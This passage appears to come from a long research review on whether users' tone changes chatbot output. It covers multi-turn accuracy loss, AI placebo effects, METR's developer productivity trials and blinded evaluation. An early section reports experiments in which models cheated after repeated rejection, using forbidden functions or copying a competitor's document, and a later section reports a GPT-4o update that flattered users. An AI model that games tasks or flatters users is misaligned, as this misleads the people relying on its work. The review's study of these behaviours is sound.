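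Chance inflates these gains somewhat because they compare the best of several settings with neutral. The same problem inflated the well-known results for emotional phrases in single prompts. The best setting also depended on the task. When Qwen3-8B worked as an agent, planning and carrying out tasks in several steps, its success rate was highest at a slightly negative setting, which Sun and colleagues suggest promotes deeper analysis. So even if a cheerful user could make a model's internal state more positive, its output would not always improve. The researchers did not test whether users can change that state, since they left the prompts unchanged.

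### How far this extends beyond Gemma

The dramatic breakdowns seem to be limited to particular models. Outside Google's models, Soligo and colleagues found them only in Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model. In an earlier, less formal test, 20% of Phi's replies showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with 34% of Gemma's. Some of the puzzles in that test were solvable, so the task did not have to be impossible to produce frustration.

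The cause is probably the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Soligo and colleagues gave several models the neutral openings of replies that had later become frustrated, and let the models finish them. Gemma's assistant version introduced high frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo. If training can create the problem and training on 280 pairs of replies can largely remove it, a result for Gemma 3 is a poor guide to later Gemma models, let alone other companies' models.

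Rule-breaking could be more widespread than visible distress, because it doesn't depend on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the calm models in the rejection experiment, but when Anthropic's researchers studied it, its desperation reading rose before it cheated. The "going badly" reading rose with repeated failures in all three models Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested.

The models responded in different ways. Steering away from "going badly" reduced cheating in all three on at least one task, but in GPT-OSS the reading without steering was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Gemma 4 never used a forbidden function that would have given it the answers to programming problems. In another test, a simulated employer kept rejecting Gemma 4's business documents as "below reference" while a competitor's document was accessible. This is closer to a dissatisfied user than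 a failing software test is, but it produced no gradual build-up. When Gemma 4 copied the document, it usually did so after at most one rejection, and steering made no difference. The instructions did not make clear whether Gemma 4 was allowed to open the file, so it may not have treated doing so as cheating.

None of these experiments covers the flagship models of late 2026, and Soligo and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever they could. The tests of rule-breaking also compare rejection with neutral replies, or many failures with few, but not a courteous "that still isn't right" with an insulting one. Repeating them on newer models therefore wouldn't show whether hostility has any effect beyond that of being told the work is wrong.

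## Does the way users give information matter more than their tone?

Users can give a chatbot all the facts in a single message, or they can start with a vague request and add the rest as it comes to mind. In most tests, giving the facts gradually has lowered accuracy far more than rudeness has.

### One instruction in five messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took about 600 instructions from existing tests, cut each one into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In the paper's first version (2025), they illustrated the method with a school problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60.

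In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, the rate of 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and finally the fact that snowballs melt. Before the last message, "three hours" is a sensible answer. The melting makes it wrong, and the model has to redo the calculation instead of adjusting its earlier answer.

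GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation and rewording it slightly. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal. Scoring counted the model's best answer at any point, which gave the split version an advantage because a single message allows only one attempt.

The researchers compared these conversations with two controls. One gave the model the original instruction. The other gave it all the pieces as a list in one message, to check whether cutting up the instruction had lost information. These are the average scores for the 15 models, calculated from the results that Laban and colleagues list for each one:

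| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Writing database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Writing commands for other software | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Describing a table | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summarising documents | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

The first four rows are percentages of right answers, and the last two are quality scores out of 100. (Two models could not fit the documents into their input and skipped the summaries.)

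Scores fell by an average of 39% relative to each model's starting score when the instruction was split. A figure caption in the first version of the paper gave 35%, but the current version gives 39% throughout, matching its results table. Its introduction also mentions a fall from 90% to 65%, which the table does not support.

When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several messages. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models lost about as large a share of their performance as weaker ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

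Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to cause the problem. The researchers divided 31 complicated instructions into one to eight pieces. In a bad run, GPT-4o scored 81 when it received the whole instruction at once, 38 when the instruction came in two pieces and 19 when it came in eight.

The drop disappeared in a translation task where each message contained two more German sentences and a request to translate everything so far. Laban and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 40.9 on a standard measure when the sentences arrived gradually and 35.9 when they arrived together. New sentences don't make the earlier translations wrong, whereas learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

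### Good runs and bad runs

The researchers repeated each conversation ten times and used the ten scores to define two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the difference between the scores in a good run and a bad one. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average (a figure gives 15%) and raised unreliability by 112%. With GPT-4.1, for example, the score fell from 82 to 71 in a good run and from 68 to 24 in a bad one.

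Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly become less reliable, with only a minor loss of ability. Their measures of ability (aptitude) and unreliability favour this conclusion when answers are simply right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in eight runs out of ten and one that solves it in two both score 100 for aptitude and 100 for unreliability. A model's average score could therefore fall from 80 to 20 without changing either measure. A high aptitude score shows that the model can sometimes solve the problem, but a user who asks once may still be unlikely to get a correct answer.

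The gap between good and bad runs can also lead users to credit their tone for an improvement it didn't cause. Suppose someone gives GPT-4.1 a task in pieces and has a bad run, scoring about 24, then repeats the pieces in a new chat with insults added. If the insults have no effect, the expected score is about 49, the average for split instructions. If the angry user instead puts all the requirements into one message, the expected score is about 74.

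### Why do models get lost?

According to Laban and colleagues, models tend to answer too early. They fill in missing details with guesses and keep relying on those guesses after the user supplies the real details. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.

Telling the models in advance that the details might arrive gradually raised scores by only about 1%. Repetition helped more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with split instructions and 65.3 when each new message repeated all the earlier ones. It scored 76.6 when the user added a final message listing every requirement, and 90.9 when it received such a list at the start of a new conversation. GPT-4o had all the information in both of these cases, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered its score by about 14 points. The final message also said that the model's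 previous answers were wrong, which may account for part of the difference.

#### Removing the model's own replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's earlier replies caused the drop in accuracy. They gave four models 103 of the split mathematics problems and replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder, keeping the user's messages. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations that had gone wrong, the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it, or had wrongly decided that the problem was impossible.

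The researchers found similar errors in real chats. In one, a user asked for code to display data with a method called UMAP, then wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model switched methods but kept a setting from the old code, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 to messages from real conversations and classified 104 (14.3%) as contaminated by something in an earlier reply.

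The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the flagged errors disappeared. They conclude that the content of the replies caused the errors, not the length of the conversation. The test rules out length as the only cause, but the result was partly inevitable, since a model can't repeat an invented fact from a reply that had been removed.

In real chats, removing the model's earlier replies does not always improve its answers. A message such as "the second reference doesn't work" makes sense only if the reply containing the references is still available. In comparisons judged by GPT-5, removing all earlier replies modestly lowered the quality of the answers, and removing the whole earlier conversation lowered it greatly. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text.

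#### Rewriting the user's messages

Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame a misunderstanding between user and model. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), they argue that a model guesses what a typical user would want, and may take the user's next message as approval of that guess. Their remedy is a second model that reads the conversation and writes one complete request for the first model to answer. It follows rules learned from five examples per task, each pairing a failed conversation with the full instruction that had worked. These are average percentages of right answers on four of the original tasks:

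| | Full instruction | Split instruction | Split, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but its scores on the four tasks average 91.1.)

The rewriting recovered more than half of the loss. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7, so the learned rules seem to matter. But one of the rules printed in the paper is to use only what the user said and ignore the AI's replies, so the improvement could come as much from removing the model's bad guesses as from understanding the user better.

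Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That is true halfway through, but the simulated user has supplied everything by the end. As further evidence, they say that models of very different strength all lose about 60% of their performance. But 60% seems to be the share the models keep, since the average loss in the original study was 39%.

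#### Training models to wait

A third approach suggests that training can help models handle instructions that arrive in pieces. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained five small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to wait or ask for missing details. Then they showed one copy of each model the whole problem in a single message and another copy the same problem spread over several messages, and trained the second copy to match the first copy's final answer.

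On split mathematics problems, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original accuracy with all the pieces listed in one message. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the split problems rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, compared with 71.5% for the original model given the list. Teaching it only to wait and ask raised its accuracy to 55.6%. With a little extra training, the models also recovered most of the loss on database queries and software commands. This lowered the smallest model's accuracy on the single-message list by 7.6 points, but the larger models' accuracy changed by at most 4.4 points.

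The training problems were new, but the researchers split them the same way as the test problems, so the models may have learned to expect this kind of conversation. Real users sometimes have nothing more to add, and a model that keeps waiting for details would annoy them. In a preliminary test, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well when the simulated user gave false numbers and corrected them later, which suggests the improvement doesn't depend entirely on a perfectly cooperative user.

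### Have newer models solved it?

Laban and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Their paper won an award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in April 2026. The committee writes in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that it discussed concerns about the dated models but considers the conclusions still relevant. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop was still 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some newer models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

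A larger study found smaller losses on a different task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models that looked up documents before answering. It split 750 questions that required several facts over multiple messages, and scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct answer. Across 1.5 million simulated conversations, scores fell by an average of 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far. Unreliability rose by 47%.

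OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest on both whole and split questions, but it still scored 5.4 points out of 100 lower when they were split. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, so not every model now loses many points, though Gemma's scores became more variable from run to run.

The cause of the loss also differed from that in the original study. Averaged over the seven search methods, turning the question into a list of conversational clues lowered scores by 5.8 points, even when all the clues arrived in one message. Spreading those clues over several messages then raised scores by 0.6 points. A search program that matches words can easily miss the right document when the wording changes, as when a clue refers to "whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". In the split version, the program searched again after each message and found some of the documents it had missed. But when it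 found all the necessary documents in both versions, the split conversations still scored 11.6 points lower, which suggests the extra searches had hidden a loss caused by spreading the question out.

### Real people using the same model

In nearly all of these experiments, a program played the user. It never forgot a fact, gave up or misunderstood the answer, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse. But few people describe a problem strictly one fact at a time. In the real chats that Huang and colleagues studied, 36.4% of the messages after the first could be answered without any of the earlier conversation.

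In a study reported in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some people used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models received the descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

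Some participants left out important symptoms, which would make a chatbot's answer worse. Others received a useful suggestion but did not act on it, which is a failure of communication, not output quality. The 60-point gap therefore isn't directly comparable to the drop in a model's score when a simulated user splits an instruction.

People can also adapt to a model without knowing which one they have. In the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, users couldn't tell which version of DALL-E they had, but they wrote fuller prompts for the newer one, evidently in response to the pictures they saw.

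In 2025, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann studied perspective-taking, using data on 667 people who answered questions both alone and with an AI. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the AI, but not when working alone. The quality of the AI's replies also varied with how much perspective-taking a person showed from moment to moment. Differences in ability between people can't easily explain changes within the same person, but the difficulty of the questions might, because people may find it easier to explain themselves on easier ones. A user who considers what information the model lacks will probably supply it, which could help whether or not the message is polite.

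Smaller differences in wording can matter too. Also in 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages to four models by adding typing errors, extra spaces, and uncertain or colourful language, without changing the clinical facts. These changes made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage the problem at home, sometimes when they needed medical care. Colourful language had the largest effect. An extra space contains no medical information, so a change of advice after one is clearly an error. Uncertain wording is harder to judge, because a patient who "thinks" they had chest pain has given the model slightly different information from one who is sure.

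### How do these effects compare with tone?

GPT-4o allows the closest comparison because researchers have tested the effects of both tone and splitting on it. Its accuracy on the 570 exam questions differed by at most 2 percentage points between the best and worst tones. Splitting school mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 93.8% to 67.9%, and splitting database requests lowered it from 93.6% to 42.3%. On these figures, splitting had more than ten times the effect of tone.

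That ratio is not a general rule, because the tasks differ. A model that guesses on a four-option exam still scores about 25%, whereas a wrong database query scores nothing. The exam prompts also contained the whole question whatever their tone, while the split instructions made the model respond before it had all the facts. Translation did not suffer when the task arrived gradually. Tone had a large effect on the old Llama2-70B, whose exam score was 27 points lower with the most abusive wording than with the politest. GPT-4o's score fell by about as much when the mathematics problems were split.

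None of these experiments varied both tone and the way information was delivered. This would be simple to do, since a simulated user could give the same details politely or rudely, in one message or several. It would show whether hostility does more harm after the model has already guessed wrong. In ordinary use, tone and delivery are hard to separate because annoyance can change what users write. One user may write "wrong again" and leave out the detail that would have corrected the mistake, while another may finally spell out every requirement.

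Laban and colleagues recommend that a user whose conversation has gone wrong ask the model to list all the requirements so far, then paste the list into a new chat. The user should check the list first, since the model may list its own earlier guesses as requirements.

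## How accurate are users' own impressions of an AI's work?

Users who think a new tone has improved a chatbot's work are usually relying on an impression. Researchers have tested how much of such an impression can come from belief alone by offering people help from an AI that didn't exist.

### Help from an AI that isn't there

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* reports two online experiments with scrambled words. In the first, the researchers analysed results from 255 of the 369 participants. They told one group that an AI would read their heart rate and expression through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. They told a second group that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes, and a third that it would not be adjusted. Everyone got the same 20 words in random order.

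People who thought the puzzles responded to their mistakes expected to do better than the group without help, and rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Both groups with a supposed helper were more likely to agree that the puzzles had adapted well (4.30 and 4.00 on a seven-point scale, against 3.54), but they did not solve significantly more of them. The group without help got 70.6% right, the mistakes group 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%, differences that could easily be due to chance.

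The second experiment had 100 participants, and the analysis covered 75 of them. Each did 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 without it. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it, and actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. Their forecast for the AI was almost exactly right, but they underestimated how many they would solve without it. Afterwards they still thought they had done better with the AI.

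People who expected more from the AI also tended to score better with it (a correlation of .28), which the researchers take as partial support for a placebo effect on performance. But the AI story raised the average forecast by three puzzles and the average score by only a fifth of a puzzle, so expectation probably didn't cause the higher scores. Something else may have raised both. For example, someone who had warmed up during the first set might both expect more and solve more in the second.

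#### Warnings that hardly registered

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower people's expectations of an AI. Their 64 participants saw one of two letters for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to identify it. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adjust the pace to their stress. The researchers told about half of them that the AI had improved people's performance, and told the rest that it was unreliable, had worsened performance and had increased stress. Everyone did half the trials with the AI "active" and half with it "inactive".

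On average, participants estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, combining estimates from before and after the task. The discouraging description made no clear difference. Their actual accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and 89.4% without it, a difference of one or two answers in 200. They were also faster with the AI, at 604 milliseconds compared with 611.

The researchers treat these small gains as a placebo effect on performance, but it's doubtful that belief in the AI produced them. Only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in it, and the gain in speed did not depend on whether they had. However, the researchers asked about belief after revealing the deception, so some people may have claimed doubts they hadn't had. Practice had a larger effect than the AI label, making people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first.

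An online follow-up gave 90 people only the discouraging description, and 46 of them had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Those 46 still expected to do slightly better with the AI (4.59 on a scale where 4 is neutral), but less so than the 44 who could continue regardless of their answers (5.11). The 46 also no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI. Expectations seem to have stayed high despite the description partly because some people hadn't taken it in.

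#### An ordinary mouse with an AI label

The most recent of these studies, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), had 28 students click on targets with a standard office mouse. The researchers told them at one stage that machine learning was smoothing the cursor's movements, and at another that a sensor under their other hand was helping. Expected performance rose from 3.61 out of 7 with no AI label to about 5.6 with either label. Speed and accuracy hardly changed, and neither workload nor usability ratings differed reliably.

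In interviews, however, most participants said they had noticed some AI support. They described the supposedly predictive mouse as smoother and faster, and one said it made large hand movements unnecessary. Nobody suspected deception, even when asked about it. The experiment had only 28 participants, so it could have missed small differences in the ratings, though the average usability score was lower with the sensor (73 out of 100) than without AI (83).

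These are the results of the three studies, using the second of the word-puzzle experiments:

| Supposed help | Expected beforehand | Judged afterwards | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adjusting word puzzles | 24.4 puzzles solved, against 21.1 without | Own performance rated higher | 24.5 solved, against 24.3 |
| AI pacing a letter task | Speed of 62, where 50 means no difference | Speed of 55 | About 1% faster |
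| AI improving a mouse | 5.6 out of 7, against 3.6 without | No reliable difference in workload or usability | At most 1% better on speed and accuracy combined |

The judgements people made afterwards probably differ because the researchers asked different questions. For the puzzles and letters, they asked people to compare their performance with and without the AI, and belief affected the answers. When they asked how demanding the task had been, the AI label made no significant difference in any of the three studies. Someone who says that a chatbot writes better drafts for polite users is making a comparison, the kind of judgement that belief affected most.

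### One chatbot with three descriptions

The sham AI produced nothing, so these studies could measure only the person's own performance. A working chatbot produces replies that people can judge. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, conducted the mental-health chatbot experiment described earlier, in which people used either GPT-3 or ELIZA. These are average ratings on a seven-point scale:

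| | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3 is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3 gives effective advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA gives effective advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

Users who were told that GPT-3 was caring rated its advice almost a point higher than those told it had no motives. Those told it was manipulative trusted it less but rated its advice about the same. The description made no significant difference for the much simpler ELIZA, which users mostly found repetitive and nonsensical. Users' beliefs about an AI seem to influence their ratings more when its replies are good enough to be interpreted in more than one way.

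Most people also did not accept the description of the chatbot as manipulative. According to MIT News, 44% of those told that it was manipulative believed it, compared with 88% of those told that it was caring. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* puts the share who saw the chatbot as malicious at only 24%.

#### Did belief change the conversation?

The evidence that people's beliefs also changed the tone of the conversation is weaker than the evidence on ratings. The trends published with the paper are for people grouped by the motive they saw in the chatbot after talking to it, not by the description the researchers had randomly assigned them to hear. Someone might have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation went badly, in which case the conversation changed the belief instead of the other way round.

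The upward trend is also weak. When users thought GPT-3 was caring, its replies became slightly more positive as the conversation went on, but the trend was significant on only one of two measures of sentiment, and the users' own messages did not become more positive. The downward trend is clearer. When users thought GPT-3 was manipulative, their messages and its replies became more negative on both measures.

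Scientific American reports that this effect was absent with ELIZA. ELIZA's replies follow fixed rules, so its absence fits the idea that a spiral develops only if the model picks up the user's mood. A stronger test would compare the messages of people who had heard different descriptions, regardless of what they came to believe.

If the spiral is real, a user who expects a chatbot to be useless could help make the conversation more negative, much as Rosenthal's students may have held back their "dull" rats.

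### Developers who thought they were faster

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the participants had never used the supposed AI before. Professionals who use a real tool for months might judge it more accurately.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

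Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut task times by 24%. After finishing the study, they estimated that it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts had also wrongly predicted reductions, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers' overall impression contradicted their own records of the time they spent on each task. They were wrong only when they looked back over months of work and guessed how long it would have taken without AI. Their final estimate was also close to their first forecast, which suggests that experience did little to correct the forecast.

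The trial measured time, not code quality, though other developers usually reviewed the work before it went into the project. Becker and colleagues also stress that the trial provides little evidence about other settings. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had high standards and averaged more than a million lines of code, which may have made AI less helpful.

#### What happened with newer tools

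METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI. For the new recruits, they took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

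METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers' beliefs about AI had begun to affect who took part in the trial and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

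The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The developers' misjudgment of it may be more lasting, because it concerns how people judge their own work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR (2026) asked about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an attractive dashboard that the project hardly needs.

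METR has reasons to doubt these averages, though it doesn't dismiss them as implausible. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed on two or more questions that their work had become at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people it e-mailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

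Users' forecasts may still contain useful information. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers can partly tell which tasks AI will help with, even when they overestimate how much. Similarly, a chatbot user might be right that one draft is better than another but wrong about how much better or why.

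Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of withheld tasks. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The researchers assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison is between two models, not between AI and no AI, but it is based on the program's running time rather than participants' impressions of the models.

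#### Simple tasks

People also overestimate AI's benefits outside programming. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people who could choose whether to use AI for simple jobs such as arithmetic and spell-checking. Participants often used AI when doing so was inefficient, and overestimated the time and effort it saved. Those who had already used AI in a session were more likely to use it again, and their overestimate of the savings became more entrenched. Participants also underestimated how much they used AI.

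### When users were right that a model had got worse

These studies could leave the impression that users' complaints about AI are mostly imagination. Some have turned out to be accurate.

In August 2025, many users complained that Claude had deteriorated. Anthropic confirmed the decline the following month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One fault had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third interfered with how the model chose its next word.

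Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could measure it. The company's own tests had missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. But many users wrongly suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality to save money at busy times. The company said that it never lowers quality because of demand.

The routing fault also affected users unevenly. If one request went to the wrong server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too, while other users noticed nothing. Suppose an affected user lost patience, began to insult Claude, and saw better answers the next day because Anthropic had corrected the routing. The improvement would be real, and a blinded judge would see it, but the insults would not have caused it.

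People can also form opposite impressions of the same model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, and withdrew it within days after complaints. According to OpenAI, people who tried the new version in an early comparison had seemed to like it, and the company's automatic tests had looked good, but a few expert testers had said that something about the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

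#### The model that supposedly slowed down for winter

Late in 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving code unfinished. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November but would look into the problem. Some users suggested that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people do less work in December.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested whether the date affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's replies. He gave it the same programming request 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with a date in December. The December replies were about 5% shorter on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, repeated the test with fewer replies and found no significant difference.

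The failed replication is inconclusive, because a small sample can easily miss a difference of 5%. A larger weakness is that Lynch used only one request, so his result is weak evidence about other prompts. The well-known result about rudeness, which came from fifty exam questions, has the same problem. A difference as small as Lynch's could also hardly explain why users were finding their code unfinished.

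Users seem to have been right about the unfinished code. In January 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was intended to reduce "laziness". No good evidence emerged for the winter explanation.

#### A test that seemed to confirm a decline

Checking a complaint with a program can also give a wrong answer. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many people took this as proof that the model had declined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was doing much to check. GPT-4's behaviour had changed a great deal, but both versions were poor at recognising primes.

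### Beliefs about one's own style

Almost all of this evidence concerns beliefs about the AI. Researchers told people that a helper existed, that a mouse was intelligent or that a chatbot cared, or asked them what difference an AI had made. No published experiment appears to have changed what users believe about the effect of their own politeness or rudeness while keeping the output the same.

These results may not apply directly to users' beliefs about tone. Someone who has sworn at chatbots for a year has a habit to defend, so their belief that it works could be stronger than one a researcher planted a minute earlier. On the other hand, a description such as "this AI cares about you" concerns the quality being rated, while a belief about tone only concerns how to get good answers, so it may affect ratings less. A user may also be polite out of habit, without any strong belief about whether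 it helps.

The message-rewriting software proposed earlier could also provide a sham treatment for tone by removing all courtesy and hostility from users' messages. Researchers would tell half the users that polite requests get better answers and the other half that blunt ones do, then have everyone try both styles on similar tasks. If each group preferred the replies to the style it was told works better, the preference would have to come from that belief or from some other difference in what the users wrote. Researchers could rule out the second explanation by having the software send the model a fixed request for each task, whatever the user typed.

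## Do blinded judges of whole conversations agree with the users?

One way to check a user's impression of a chatbot's work is to show the conversation to someone else. In studies that compared the two, users and outside judges tended to agree about which model is best on average but often disagreed about particular conversations. Most outside judges also read the user's messages, so they know whether the user was polite, which could bias their ratings.

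### Who is blind to what?

The best-known blinded test of chatbots is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't favour a model because of its reputation. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

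Arena's voters know how they addressed the models because they wrote the prompt. Both models receive the same words, so this doesn't bias the choice between A and B, but it also means the votes can't show whether manners matter. A rude voter sees two answers to a rude prompt and none to a polite version. The "both are bad" button comes closest to an absolute rating, but rude voters may press it more often because they ask harder questions or are harder to please. Standards can also shift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses votes on unchanged model versions to argue that people now expect more.

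*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 reads the user's messages and two models' answers, then picks a winner. Its choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. The judge sees the user's style, but the style is the same for every model because the researchers wrote the user's messages in advance. A human judge would need to read those messages too. For example, one follow-up tells the model to start every sentence with the letter A, and a judge couldn't mark the answer without knowing that.

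A later test came closer to hiding the user's style, though for a different reason. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) wrote 273 conversations of up to ten turns for *MultiChallenge* and asked models to answer the last message. Human raters reviewed six anonymous replies side by side. An LLM judge that read the whole conversation agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time. The researchers therefore had people write a yes-or-no question for each conversation that a judge could answer from the final reply alone, and agreement rose to 93%. In one conversation, for example, the user mentions his girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes, so the judge only has to say whether any recipe contains nuts.

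A judge who sees only the recipes and the question about nuts can't tell whether the user said please. But other tests show the judge the conversation. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a version for spoken conversations, gives the judge the conversation history along with the criterion. *T1-Bench* (2026) gives its LLM judge everything, including the simulated user's messages, and had six people rate 60 of the conversations for helpfulness and coherence. In *DialFork* (2026), people and the LLM judge both read the transcript and the user's goal.

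Sometimes the judge has to take the user's style into account. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) hid the models' identities and the experimental condition, and randomised the order of the dialogues. But it asked the judge which system the user would find more satisfying, and one criterion was how well the replies suited the user's way of communicating.

### Users and outsiders on the same work

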